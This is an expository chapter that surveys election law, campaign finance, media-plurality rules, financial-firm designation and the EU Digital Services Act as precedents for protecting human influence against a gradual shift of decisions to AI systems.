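A legislature that wanted to protect people's influence over decisions could draw on precedents in election law, campaign-finance law and media law. Judges and officials in each field have had to decide when a loss of influence is serious enough to act on, and they have done this most readily for votes.

### Votes of unequal weight

In the early 1960s Alabama still elected its legislature from districts based on the census of 1900. The state constitution required legislators to redraw the map every ten years, but they had not done so, even as people moved to the cities. Jefferson County, which includes Birmingham, had one state senator for more than 600,000 people, while Lowndes County had one for about 15,000. Voters in districts with roughly a quarter of the population could elect a majority in either house.

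In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964) the US Supreme Court held that the Equal Protection Clause requires both houses of a state legislature to have districts of roughly equal population. Chief Justice Warren reasoned that diluting someone's vote can deny the right to vote as effectively as stopping that person from voting.

Suppose one district has 100,000 people and another has 400,000, and each elects one member. If the same proportion of people vote in both, a vote in the smaller district has four times the weight. In a state with six districts of the smaller size and four of the larger, the small districts have 600,000 of the 2.2 million people, or 27%, but elect six of the ten members. The remedy is ten districts of 220,000 people each. A judge can work this out from census figures, without knowing how anyone voted or why the legislature didn't redraw the map.

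Alabama's voters lost influence somewhat as in the employers example. Families moved lawfully, one at a time, over sixty years, and no single move noticeably weakened anyone's vote. The legislature was at fault for not redrawing the map, but the Court's rule did not depend on that. On the same day, the Court struck down a Colorado plan that voters in every county had approved by referendum. Courts can therefore act on a gradual loss of influence that nobody intended, if they can measure it and one body has the power to correct it. States now redraw their districts after each ten-year census, so the inequality can't build up for sixty years.

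### Equal districts and unequal chances

Equal populations don't guarantee equal influence, because whoever draws the boundaries can decide which votes matter. For example, a state might have 500 voters in five districts of 100, with 200 supporting party A and 300 supporting party B. If A's legislators draw the map, they can put 60 of A's supporters in each of three districts and spread the other 20 over the remaining two. Party A then wins three of the five seats with 40% of the votes. This is partisan gerrymandering, and every district passes the equal-population test in *Reynolds*.

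In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the Supreme Court considered maps that Republicans had drawn in North Carolina and Democrats had drawn in Maryland. A legislator in charge of the North Carolina map had said he proposed ten Republican seats and three Democratic ones because he did not think eleven to two was possible. Although the partisan purpose was hardly in doubt, five justices held that federal courts cannot decide such cases. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that courts had no manageable standard for deciding how much partisan advantage is too much. Fairness might mean seats in proportion to votes, more competitive districts or respect for county lines, and a map that does well on one of these can do badly on another. He left the matter to Congress and the states, and some states have assigned map-drawing to independent commissions.

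Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought a state's own districting criteria could supply the standard for judging its map. A computer can draw thousands of maps that follow those criteria without considering party, and a court can check whether the real map is an extreme outlier. An expert had drawn 3,000 such maps for North Carolina, and every one would have produced at least one more Democratic seat than the legislature's map. This method is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can measure gerrymandering, but it is less complete on how far from the middle of the range a map may lie, which the majority thought judges had no authority to settle.

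Claims about race had a firmer basis because Congress had passed a statute, the Voting Rights Act. In 1980 four justices read Section 2 of the act as forbidding only deliberate discrimination. Critics objected that intent is too hard to prove, and in 1982 Congress amended the section to cover voting rules that *result* in members of a racial group having less opportunity than others to elect representatives of their choice. It added that no group has a right to seats in proportion to its numbers. For about four decades after that, a group of voters could win by showing, among other things, that a map left them with too little influence. They did not have to prove why legislators had drawn it.

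The Supreme Court narrowed that protection considerably in *Louisiana v. Callais*. After the 2020 census, Louisiana adopted a map in which one of its six congressional districts had a Black majority. A federal judge ruled that the map probably violated Section 2, so the legislature drew a second majority-Black district, which stretched about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge. Other voters then challenged the new map as racial discrimination. In April 2026 six justices agreed with them, holding that Section 2 had never required the second district.

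Justice Alito's majority opinion changed what claimants must show. They must draw their alternative map without using race, and it must meet the state's other lawful aims just as well, including any target for party seats and the protection of particular incumbents. Claimants must also show that party loyalty doesn't explain why Black and white voters support different candidates. Evidence of older discrimination, or of its continuing effects on society, now counts for much less than evidence of deliberate discrimination today. Alito wrote that claimants need not prove intent, but the evidence must support a "strong inference" of it. He argued that Congress could go no further, because the Fifteenth Amendment, which the Act enforces, forbids only purposeful discrimination.

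Kagan, again dissenting, imagined a circular district in the middle of a state, 90% Black and surrounded by five districts that are 90% white. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices and attaches each to a different new district. If the six original districts had equal populations and the other 10% of people in the outer five were Black, Black residents would go from 90% of one district to about 23% of each of the six new ones. Each vote would weigh the same as before, but where voting follows racial lines, Black voters could no longer elect anyone.

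Under the new test, the legislature could probably defend this map by saying it wanted another Republican seat. If Black voters in the state mostly support Democrats, no alternative map could both keep the circle intact and create that seat. States can therefore defend against a claim that federal courts still hear by citing a partisan aim that those courts refuse to judge. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* says the change significantly narrows the circumstances in which voters can bring these claims. CBS News' *Supreme Court weakens Voting Rights Act in major redistricting case* reports that Kagan thought the new burden "well-nigh impossible" to meet, and that Louisiana's governor suspended the state's U.S. House primaries so that legislators could draw new maps.

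The majority in *Callais* kept the equal-population rule from *Reynolds* and treated it as a fixed limit on every map. It also relied on computer mapping, which the *Rucho* majority had declined to use as a standard. Alito reasoned that because computers can now produce millions of maps, claimants should have no trouble finding a suitable alternative if one exists. Better measurement did not settle either case because the justices disagreed about what voters were entitled to.

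### Money and the shrinking definition of corruption

Campaign-finance law in the United States grew out of a scandal with an identifiable exchange. The Nixon administration had decided not to raise price supports for milk. After meeting industry leaders, Nixon changed his mind and had aides tell the dairymen to reaffirm a $2 million pledge to his campaign before he announced the increase. Kagan recounts the episode, drawing on a Senate committee's report, in her dissent in the Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). In 1974 Congress responded by limiting what donors could give and what campaigns and their supporters could spend.

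In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending but upheld limits on contributions to candidates, because large contributions create a risk of corrupt deals and lead the public to suspect them. The Court also rejected Congress's aim of making political influence more equal. It wrote that the government may not restrict some people's speech to enhance the "relative voice" of others.

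For a time the justices accepted a broader idea of harm that didn't depend on anyone having made a deal. In *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), they upheld a Michigan law that stopped corporations from using their general funds to support or oppose candidates. Justice Marshall, writing for the majority, called the harm a distortion. A company that earns $10 million selling toothpaste can spend that money on an election, even though the sales show only that people like its toothpaste, not that they support its politics. In *Colorado II* (2001), the Court defined corruption to include a donor's "undue influence on an officeholder's judgment", according to Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026).

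*Citizens United* (2010) overruled *Austin* and let corporations spend without limit on elections, as long as they act independently of candidates. *McCutcheon* (2014) struck down the cap on a donor's total contributions to federal candidates and parties, then $123,200 over two years. Chief Justice Roberts's controlling opinion limited corruption to exchanges of money for official acts and the appearance of such exchanges.

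The 2026 case concerned limits on what a political party may spend in coordination with its candidates. Congress set these limits partly to stop donors from using a party to get around the limit on donations to a candidate. On 30 June six justices held that the limits violate the right to free speech, and overruled *Colorado II*. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that influence, access and gratitude are not grounds for restricting campaign money, because it is natural for people to support candidates who share their views and for candidates to respond to their supporters.

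Kagan replied with arithmetic. A donor may give a candidate $7,000 for a primary and a general election. The same donor can write one cheque to a joint fund that covers the candidate, the national party and the party's committees in all 50 states:

- $7,000 for the candidate;
- $44,300 for the national party;
- $10,000 for each state party, or $500,000 in all.

The total is $551,300. The state parties usually pass their shares on to the national party, sometimes on the same day. With no limit on coordinated spending, the national party can use the money to pay the candidate's bills. The candidate can therefore benefit from almost 80 times the official maximum.

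The majority called the worry about evasion serious but thought other rules dealt with it. A gift that a donor directs to a particular candidate through a party still counts towards the $7,000, and parties must disclose what they receive and spend. The majority also pointed out that most states let parties coordinate fairly freely with candidates for state office, and that no evidence of corruption by this route had emerged there. Quoting *McCutcheon*, Kavanaugh added that when money passes through a party, "the chain of attribution grows longer" and several people share the credit. This reasoning resembles the causal requirement that regulators face elsewhere, because a gift becomes harder to connect to a favour as the money passes through more hands.

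Kagan's account of how the money moves is more convincing than the majority's confidence in the remaining rules. But in her dissent she used the majority's definition of harm. She argued that the limits prevented corrupt exchanges, and she dismissed the reference to undue influence in *Colorado II* as a passing remark that had not affected the result. None of the three justices who wanted to keep the limits defended them as a way to protect ordinary voters' influence.

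The narrow definition of corruption leaves out influence that donors gain without an exchange. If a senator promises one donor a subsidy in return for $500,000, both have committed a crime. Suppose instead that 100 donors from the same industry each give that much to the senator's joint fund and ask for nothing. The senator, who will need them again in six years, votes for the subsidy. The industry gets the same result, but there was no exchange, and Congress may not limit the donations merely because they bought influence.

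### Lessig's "dependence corruption"

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argues in *Republic, Lost* (2011) that an institution can be corrupt, even though everyone in it may be honest, when it comes to depend on the wrong people. He calls this "dependence corruption." The framers of the Constitution meant the House of Representatives to depend on the people alone. In practice, candidates have a realistic chance with the voters only if they first raise enough money from a tiny fraction of the population. Members of Congress who spend much of their working week asking for money learn what donors like to hear, and adjust.

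Lessig's argument resembles the one that Kulveit and colleagues make about AI. Both hold that institutions serve the people they depend on, regardless of their formal rules, and that the harm comes from a change in that dependence, which can happen without any single wrongful act. The Supreme Court has so far not adopted Lessig's view. He filed a brief in *McCutcheon* collecting evidence that the framers used the word "corruption" to describe institutions as well as individuals, but the controlling opinion limited corruption to quid pro quo exchanges.

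The election-law scholar Richard Hasen, who also favours campaign-finance limits, objects that dependence corruption is really an argument for political equality. If all citizens gave candidates the same amount, candidates would depend on money just as much, but Lessig would have no complaint. His objection must therefore be that a few people give most of the money, and *Buckley* rules out restricting speech to equalise influence. Lessig answers that his concern is whom Congress depends on, not how much each person speaks. The distinction is real, but judges would struggle to apply it without asking whether donors were representative enough of the public, which is largely a question about equality.

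Other critics deny that there is a harm, because influence in a free society is always unequal. A newspaper editor, a popular singer and a retired person with time to knock on doors all have more of it than most voters, and nobody proposes to limit them to the average. To equalise influence, they argue, officials would have to decide whose speech was excessive, and the politicians who wrote the rules would have the most to gain from silencing challengers. This is a powerful objection to limits on spending, but it has less force against measures that give other people more influence. Lessig's preferred remedy is to give every voter a voucher to spend on candidates. Seattle has used a similar system since 2017, with four $25 vouchers for each resident, and the Washington Supreme Court upheld it in 2019 without requiring the city to prove that anyone had been corrupted.

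### Concentrated control of the media

Media law goes further than campaign-finance law because officials can act when one owner has too much influence, without alleging a quid pro quo or a breach of any rule. In the United Kingdom, the Enterprise Act 2002 lets a minister intervene in a media merger on public interest grounds, including the need for a "sufficient plurality" of people controlling the media that serve each audience. The communications regulator, Ofcom, advises on plurality, and the Competition and Markets Authority can then investigate in depth. The minister makes the final decision.

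The best-known case began in December 2016, when 21st Century Fox offered to buy the 61% of the broadcaster Sky it did not already own. The Murdoch family's trust had substantial influence over both Fox and News Corp, which publishes *The Times* and *The Sun*. In 2018 the CMA concluded that the purchase would give the family too much control over news across television, radio, newspapers and the internet, and too much influence over public opinion and the political agenda. That finding did not depend on misconduct, or on proof that the family had ever changed the result of a vote. The minister was prepared to allow the deal if Fox sold Sky News to Disney, but Comcast outbid Fox and bought Sky itself.

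The Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient", so deciding what is sufficient takes judgment. Ofcom informs that judgment by gathering evidence on how many people use each news source, how much they use it and how much they trust it. One of its measures counts how often people name each provider when asked where they get their news, which allows a rough comparison between a television channel and a website.

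German law shows what can go wrong when officials try to measure influence over opinion more exactly. It presumes that a television group has dominant power over opinion once its channels reach 30% of the audience. In 2006 the commission that applies the rule opposed the publisher Axel Springer's plan to buy the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1, whose channels had about 22%. The commission converted Springer's newspapers and other media into equivalent shares of the television audience and reached a total above 40%. Years later the courts held that blocking the purchase had been unlawful, in a dispute that ended only in 2014. Audience share is a usable measure within television, but the commission had no settled method for converting readers of a newspaper such as Springer's *Bild* into television viewers.

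The European Media Freedom Act extends this kind of review to every EU member state. Most of the regulation has applied since August 2025. Article 22 requires each country to have rules for assessing media mergers that could significantly affect pluralism and editorial independence. This assessment must be separate from the competition law review. Authorities have to consider how the merger would affect the formation of public opinion, what other business interests the parties have, how they would protect their editors' independence, and whether they could survive economically without the deal. The Article sets no ceiling on concentration, so much will depend on how national authorities apply it, and there is little experience of that yet.

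The British test and Article 22 both apply only to mergers. If a newspaper group gains most of a country's readers because its rivals close one after another, its influence may grow just as much, but officials have no transaction that would prompt them to assess it. Ofcom recommended periodic reviews of plurality in 2012, but the government did not then legislate for them. The German presumption handles this better because it also covers groups that reach 30% by attracting viewers.

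### What the protected cases have in common

Courts and legislatures have mostly protected political influence where they could count a unit, prove an exchange of money for favors, or identify an owner. Equal districts are based on a count of people, the remaining limits on campaign contributions are based on the danger of such an exchange, and media merger rules apply to an identifiable prospective owner. U.S. law has offered little protection where all three are missing, as in Lessig's account of a Congress dependent on its funders.

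The pattern does not hold everywhere. North Carolina voters could identify the legislators who drew the district map and compare it with 3,000 simulated alternatives, but they still lost their case. Campaigns report their donations to the dollar, yet the Court forbids Congress to equalize them. Counting a loss helps only if people already agree on what each person should have. Americans accept that everyone is entitled to an equal vote, but they have never agreed that everyone is entitled to an equal share of campaign spending or that each party is entitled to a proportional share of seats.

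British ministers can intervene in media mergers to protect a "sufficient" plurality of owners, although nobody has defined "sufficient". American judges applied a loose test of racial vote dilution for decades. In both cases a legislature had chosen the vague standard, and officials had a specific merger or electoral map to approve or reject. A statute can therefore protect influence without measuring it exactly, although in the United States it must also survive constitutional limits such as those in *Callais*.

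More importantly for gradual disempowerment, these laws all address how influence is divided among people, not how much people have in total. Equal districts would satisfy *Reynolds* even if the legislature they elected no longer decided anything, and a hundred independent newspapers would provide plurality even if AI wrote all of them.

In the employers example, nobody has decided what share of decisions people are entitled to, and nobody buys a favour. A regulator could identify the three vendors as owners, so a rule like the British one might stop two of them from merging, but the 2,000 employers would keep delegating to whichever vendors remained. Alabama's districts are the most useful precedent, because the Court corrected a slow loss without having to blame the people who had caused it by moving, and the census now provides a regular check. To copy that approach, a legislature would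 first have to decide what people should keep, such as the ability to take essential tasks back from AI.

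## Designating financial firms by their importance to the system

In 2008, financial firms took steps that looked sensible one at a time but together nearly brought down the banking system, which gave regulators a problem like that of the 2,000 employers. Legislatures responded partly with designation, a formal decision that a firm must accept extra duties because of its size, reach or importance, without any finding of fault. Finance has the longest experience with this method, but the EU has since designated online platforms by their number of users, and it presumes that AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing pose systemic risks.

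### Safe banks in an unsafe system

Before the crisis, supervisors mostly examined banks one at a time. They checked above all that each bank had enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. A bank short of capital can raise more, or sell assets and repay debts, and either step is prudent for a single bank.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and $5 billion of capital, and wants to keep its capital at 5% of its assets. If the assets lose 1% of their value, the bank has $99 billion of assets and $4 billion of capital, and can restore the ratio by selling $19 billion of assets. If only one bank does this, other investors will probably buy the assets without much effect on prices. But if 20 such banks hold similar assets, they will all try to sell at once, for a total of $380 billion, and the price may fall by another 1%. If it does,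 each bank loses a further $0.8 billion and has to sell another $15.2 billion of assets. Each bank has then shrunk from $100 billion to $64 billion after two 1% falls in price, even though its supervisor saw it respond correctly both times.

Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, warned in a speech in 2000 that supervisors could miss such dangers by looking at firms separately. He argued for more macroprudential regulation, which aims to limit risks to the financial system as a whole. These include risks from firms' debts to one another, many firms holding the same assets, and borrowing that builds up in good years.

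Bank supervisors also had little authority over some of the firms that mattered most in 2008. Lehman Brothers was an investment bank, and AIG was an insurer that had sold protection against defaults on mortgage-linked securities. The US government had to commit $85 billion to rescue AIG. In the Congressional Record for February 2026, Representative Bill Foster recalls that Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, described AIG as a well-run insurer "with a hedge fund grafted onto it".

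### Who decides, and on what grounds

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) to look for risks across the US financial system. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the other voting members are the heads of eight federal financial agencies and an independent insurance expert.

Section 113 of the Act lets the Council put a non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, at least two thirds of the voting members then serving must agree, including the Treasury Secretary. That means seven votes when all ten seats are filled. Because the President appoints the Treasury Secretary, the Council cannot designate a company against the administration's wishes.

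The Council can designate a company if it makes either of two findings. The first is that "material financial distress" at the company could pose a threat to US financial stability. The second is that the company's activities could pose such a threat because of their nature, scale, concentration or links with other firms, whether or not the company is in trouble. A possible threat is enough in both cases, and the Council does not have to find that the company has broken a rule or that a crisis is under way.

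*MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016), the leading court decision on designation, lists the ten factors the Council must consider. They include how much the company has borrowed, how much it relies on short-term funding, its dealings with other large financial firms, its importance as a source of credit (with separate attention to poorer communities), and how closely other agencies already regulate it. The Council may also consider any other risk-related factor it thinks appropriate.

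A designated company must meet Federal Reserve standards for capital, borrowing, access to cash, risk management and the concentration of its exposures. It must also write a resolution plan, often called a living will, explaining how it could be wound up in an orderly way if it failed.

Under section 113 of the Act, the Council can designate a company only if at least 85% of its revenue or its assets come from or relate to financial activities. It could not designate an AI company below that threshold, even if every US bank bought its software from that company.

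### Four designations, and none left

The Council has designated four companies under section 113: AIG and the lender GE Capital in July 2013, the insurer Prudential Financial that September, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. It relied on the first ground, financial distress, in all four cases. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that only MetLife sued.

The Council lifted GE Capital's designation in June 2016, after the firm had more than halved its assets, cut its short-term borrowing and given up its US banks. This is the best evidence that designation can make a firm less dangerous, although GE Capital's parent, General Electric, also had commercial reasons to retreat from finance. The Council released AIG in September 2017, after it too had shrunk, and Prudential in October 2018, even though Prudential had grown since 2013. No non-bank has been under designation by this route since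 then.

In 2012 the Council used a related power to designate eight clearing and payment organisations, which sit between the parties to financial trades. These designations have lasted better, and all eight remain in place. The organisations' importance is easier to demonstrate, because almost every large firm uses them and few alternatives exist.

### *MetLife*: likelihood, damage and cost

MetLife learned in July 2013 that it was under review. It met the Council's staff 12 times, submitted more than 21,000 pages and had a hearing. The Council then voted 9–1 to designate it. In March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington overturned the decision, for three reasons.

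The first concerned the likelihood of distress. The Council's 2012 guidance divided its analysis into six categories. Three (size, links with other firms and how hard the company would be to replace) measured how far a company's distress would spread. The other three (borrowing, reliance on funding that could vanish quickly, and existing regulation) measured how vulnerable the company was to distress. When the Council designated MetLife, it used all six only to measure the effects of distress, and it denied that it had to assess how likely distress was. Collyer ruled that an agency may change its policy but must admit the change and give reasons, whereas the Council had insisted throughout that it had changed nothing.

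Collyer also found that the Council had assumed the damage instead of estimating it. Its guidance required an impairment of the financial system severe enough to do significant damage to the economy, but the Council had mostly added up what other firms had at stake. It noted, for instance, that investors holding $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife security could suffer losses, but did not estimate the size of those losses. MetLife wanted it to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, which creditors could seize if MetLife didn't pay. The Council replied that creditors might sell the collateral in a hurry and depress prices, but it did not estimate that effect either. In her view, the first ground for designation requires a "causal connection" between the company's distress and the wider harm, and the Council had not shown one.

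The third reason was the Council's refusal to consider cost. MetLife said designation would impose billions of dollars in regulatory costs and might weaken the company it was meant to strengthen. The Council answered that Dodd-Frank did not require it to weigh costs. Collyer, relying on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision, held that the Council could not count the benefits of designation and refuse to consider the costs. The Federal Reserve had not yet written the standards that MetLife would have to meet, so neither side could calculate the costs or the benefits with any precision.

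Jacob Lew, then Treasury Secretary, complained that the court had "imposed new requirements that Congress never enacted", as Shearman's *US Financial Stability Oversight Council Files Appeal to Metlife Decision* (2016) reports. His complaint is strongest on cost, which is not among the ten listed factors. It is weaker on likelihood, because the Council had promised to examine a company's vulnerability and could have openly withdrawn that promise. It is hardest to judge on damage. Losses in a panic depend on how frightened investors behave, so a reliable forecast may be impossible, but without any estimate a court can't tell a dangerous firm from one that is merely large.

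The government dropped its appeal in January 2018, after a change of administration. One district judge's opinion does not bind other courts, so the question of cost remains open.

### Guidance that changes with the administration

The Council has rewritten its guidance twice since 2012, and on 25 March 2026 it voted unanimously to propose another rewrite. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) describes the proposal as generally reinstating the 2019 guidance, which the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) replaced.

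| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address risky activities before designating a firm | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assess how likely the firm's distress is | Disputed in *MetLife* | Yes | No | Yes |
| Designate only if benefits justify costs | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harm that counts as a threat | Significant damage to the economy | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

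The proposal was not yet final in early October 2026, so the 2023 guidance still applied. Comments closed on 14 May. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the Council's July meeting reported that members had heard a summary of the comments and would keep working towards a final text. At its next meeting, on 29 September, the Council voted on its budget and minutes (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026).

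Under an activities-based approach, the Council looks for a product or practice that could endanger the system, whichever firms engage in it, and asks the agencies that regulate the firms involved to respond. MortgagePoint's *Treasury Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this would avoid having to "single out individual firms". A good argument for this approach is that borrowers can move to firms the Council hasn't designated. If 40 funds make the same kind of risky loan and the Council designates only the largest, the other 39 can take on its borrowers, much as an order to one employer in the invented economy would leave 1,999 competitors free to delegate.

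The approach reduces the need for a single addressee, but it depends on other agencies having suitable powers and using them. The Council can formally recommend action to these agencies but cannot compel it. Its March 2026 proposal would add one step, in which the Council sends an agency a written notice and asks for a written reply by a set date. The Council has had mixed results with money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and let investors withdraw at any time. In 2012 it proposed recommendations for tighter rules after the Securities and Exchange Commission had failed to agree on any. The Commission adopted new rules in 2014, but investors rushed to withdraw from some of these funds again in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve had to step in.

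If other agencies couldn't deal with a risk, the Council could still consider designating a company, but only after more analysis. It would assess how likely the company was to fall into distress, assuming a weak economy and a financial industry already under stress. It would not have to conclude that distress was likely, but it would use the assessment to estimate the benefits of designation, which would have to justify the costs.

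That estimate could determine whether designation is worth its cost. Suppose that a hypothetical company's collapse would cost the economy $500 billion, and that designation would halve the chance of a collapse at a cost of $1 billion a year. If the chance of a collapse is 1% a year, designation saves an average of $2.5 billion a year, well above its cost. If the chance is 0.1%, it saves only $250 million. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk for a company that has never failed. The proposal acknowledges that crises can arise from combinations of events with no clear precedent, which makes financial stability policy hard to quantify.

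Delay is another problem. Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, said in 2023 that a designation under the 2019 guidance could take six years. In the employers example, people's share of decisions would fall to 53% in that time. The Council lists possible delay among the main drawbacks of its proposal. The Council would also give the company and its regulators a chance to remove the danger before designation. It generally expects them to do so within 180 days. The law firm Debevoise concludes in *Back to the Future* (2026) that the proposal would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation".

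Congress may make part of this change permanent. In February 2026 the House passed a bill that would require the Council to work with a company and its main regulator before designating the company (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Rep. Foster’s Bipartisan FSOC Improvement Act Passes House*, 2026). If the bill becomes law, a later Council could not drop that step by rewriting its guidance.

Even in its 2023 form, designation keeps some of the usual requirements. The Council needs no breach, victim or past harm, but it must still name one financial company and describe how trouble at the company, or the company's activities, could damage the economy. This still requires a causal chain, although the chain runs from an imagined event to a predicted harm. The 2026 proposal would restore part of the event requirement by having the Council assess how probable the imagined event is and whether preventing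 it is worth the money.

### Scoring banks by formula

Regulators rely much more on arithmetic for the largest banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres, designed a score that measures a bank's importance to the global financial system. The score does not measure how likely the bank is to fail, so it avoids the dispute about likelihood in *MetLife*. Each country writes the resulting capital requirement into its own rules.

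The score has five categories, each weighted 20%: size, cross-border activity, links with other financial firms, complexity, and substitutability, which is how hard it would be for others to take over the bank's services. In each category, regulators divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. They express the result in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a bank with 2% of the total scores 200 in that category.

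The example below uses invented figures for a bank and one measure per category. The real score uses 13 measures, averaged within the categories, and caps the substitutability category at 500 points.

| Category | Bank (€ billion) | Sample total (€ billion) | Basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,800 | 90,000 | 200 |
| Cross-border activity | 750 | 25,000 | 300 |
| Links with other financial firms | 250 | 10,000 | 250 |
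| Substitutability | 1,500 | 100,000 | 150 |
| Complexity | 10,500 | 300,000 | 350 |

The average is 250. A bank counts as globally important from 130 points, and the score then places it in one of five buckets, each with its own capital surcharge:

- 130 to 229 points: 1%
- 230 to 329 points: 1.5%
- 330 to 429 points: 2%
- 430 to 529 points: 2.5%
- 530 to 629 points: 3.5%

The surcharge is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The invented bank is in the second bucket, so if its risk-weighted assets are €600 billion, it needs €9 billion of capital on top of its other requirements. The top bucket has always been empty, because it is meant to discourage banks from growing into it. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, included 29 banks in the list it published in November 2025.

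A bank can lower its surcharge by becoming less important to the system. If the invented bank cut its complexity figure from €10,500 billion to €7,200 billion, its score would fall to 228 and it would need €3 billion less capital. Regulators intend this incentive, but it also rewards cosmetic changes. Researchers have found that some banks reduce the relevant activities just before the end of the year, when regulators measure them, and resume them afterwards. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead.

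Two bank failures in March 2023 exposed the limits of such lists. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion of assets, was not close to qualifying for the global list. It was also below the size at which the strictest US rules automatically apply, which a 2018 law had raised from $50 billion to $250 billion. When its depositors fled, US officials declared its failure a threat to the whole system and protected even its uninsured deposits. A week later the Swiss government arranged an emergency sale of Credit Suisse, which had been on the global list for years and met its capital requirements. The extra capital required of listed banks did not save it, though more banks might have failed without such surcharges.

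### Sudden collapse and slow loss

Regulators designed these tools for a collapse that takes days. A capital surcharge requires a bank to hold extra capital so that it can absorb a sudden loss. The employers in the invented economy suffer no sudden loss and may become more profitable every year, so extra capital would not help them keep people in charge of decisions.

The test for designation is also poorly suited to protecting human influence, because the Council looks for damage to the economy, and delegation to AI might make the economy grow. Under its 2026 proposal, the Council would also consider whether financial regulation constrains growth and so poses a risk to stability. A body that applied the same reasoning to human influence might treat limits on delegation, rather than delegation itself, as the danger.

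A less obvious weakness of the relative score is that it stays the same if every bank doubles in size, because it measures each bank's share of a total. Likewise, each of the 2,000 employers would score 5 basis points for its share of delegated decisions in both the first year and the tenth, while people's share of all decisions fell from 90% to 35%. The United States partly avoids this problem with a second formula for its largest banks. That formula multiplies most of a bank's figures by fixed numbers, so a bank's score rises as it grows even if its rivals grow just as fast. A measure of a slow, shared loss would need a similar fixed baseline.

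Designation suits the three vendors much better than the employers. If they have equal shares of the market, each scores 3,333. After eight years AI makes 57% of all decisions, so if one vendor's systems stopped working, about 19% of the economy's decisions would go unmade until employers found a substitute. Financial regulators understand sudden events of this kind, and the slow loss of skills makes this one dangerous.

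The EU already designates technology suppliers for this reason. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, European financial regulators can designate a supplier as critical based on how many financial firms depend on it, how hard it would be to replace and how badly its failure would disrupt financial services. In November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. The regulators can inspect these suppliers and make recommendations to them, and national authorities can, as a last resort, require financial firms to stop using one.

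Under a similar law for the whole economy, regulators could justify requiring regular rehearsals of essential tasks without AI as preparation for a breakdown, much as banks write living wills in case they fail. The justification would weaken as AI vendors became more reliable. If three vendors could guarantee that their systems would never fail at the same time, and each could take over the others' customers within an hour, a regulator concerned only with collapse would have no reason to require the rehearsals.

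One macroprudential tool does respond to a slow build-up. Under the Basel rules, a country can require all its banks to hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast compared with the economy. The Basel Committee's guide starts from how far the ratio of credit to national income is above its long-term trend. The suggested buffer is zero until this gap reaches 2 percentage points, then rises steadily to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at 10 points, so a gap of 6 points suggests a buffer of 1.25%. National authorities don't have to follow the guide, and they can require the buffer without showing that any one bank lent too much.

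An equivalent for the employers might track the share of essential tasks that staff could still perform without AI, and require everyone to rehearse more often as that share fell. It would lack the decades of data on lending booms and crises that support the credit buffer. The credit buffer also depends on officials being willing to act in good times. The Bank of England had raised its buffer to 1% before the pandemic and cut it to zero in March 2020 so that banks could keep lending. The Federal Reserve has had the same power since 2016 but has never set the buffer above zero.

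## Systemic-risk duties for large online platforms in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, covers online services that carry other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. It designates the largest of them, much as regulators designate banks. These services must look for and reduce harm that they may do to society, including harm that involves nothing illegal.

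### The yearly cycle

Under Article 33, the European Commission designates any online platform or search engine that averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The Commission doesn't have to find that the service is dangerous. It can usually rely on the company's own figures, because services have to publish their user numbers every six months. By the end of August 2026, it had designated 28 services, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

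A threshold based only on reach is quick to apply. The European Commission's (2025) report *on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* gives the example of Shein, a fashion retailer that opened its site to outside sellers in June 2023. Shein reported 108 million monthly users in the EU in February 2024, and the Commission designated it two months later. By comparison, the US Financial Stability Oversight Council took 17 months to designate MetLife.

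Companies can still dispute who counts as a user. Zalando, a German fashion site that sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, argued that only about 30 million of its more than 83 million monthly users should count. In September 2025, the EU's General Court upheld Zalando's designation as a very large online platform because the company could not show which users had seen only its own goods.

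A company has four months after designation to comply with the extra duties, which follow a yearly cycle:

- Assessment (Article 34): the company identifies and assesses the systemic risks that arise from its service. It must also do this before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
- Mitigation (Article 35): it takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found.
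- Audit (Article 37): an independent firm, which the company pays, checks whether it has complied. The company then has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations.
- Supervision: the Commission reviews the reports, which the company must also publish, and can demand documents and data. It can accept binding commitments from the company or fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

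Article 36 adds a faster procedure for serious threats to public security or public health. The Commission can require companies to examine any part they play in the crisis and address it, normally for no more than three months. Each company chooses its own measures.

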